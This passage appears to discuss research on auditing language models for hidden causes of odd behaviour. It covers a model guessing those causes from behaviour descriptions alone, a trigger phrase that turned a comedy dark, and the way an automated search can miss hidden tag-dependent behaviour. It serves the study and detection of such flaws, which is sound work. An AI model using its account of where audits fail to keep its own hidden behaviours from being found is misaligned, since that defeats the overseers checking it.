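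Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that auditors need explanations to come up with hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a white-box tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the true cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. They expect a leading model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find the cause of such a behaviour. If so, an auditor could generate a long list of guesses and test each one directly, which would turn much of discovery into repeated confirmation.

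There were only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. The guesses also start from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. The researchers' own search shows that a model can notice some of these behaviours without using explanations. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", a fault that few people would think to check for. A complete investigation cost about two dollars.

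But the search kept only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of a prompt's answers and that the model reviewing those answers flagged as unexpected. If a knee model grades every tagged radiograph correctly, such a review would find nothing unexpected until someone tested the knee model on radiographs without the tag.
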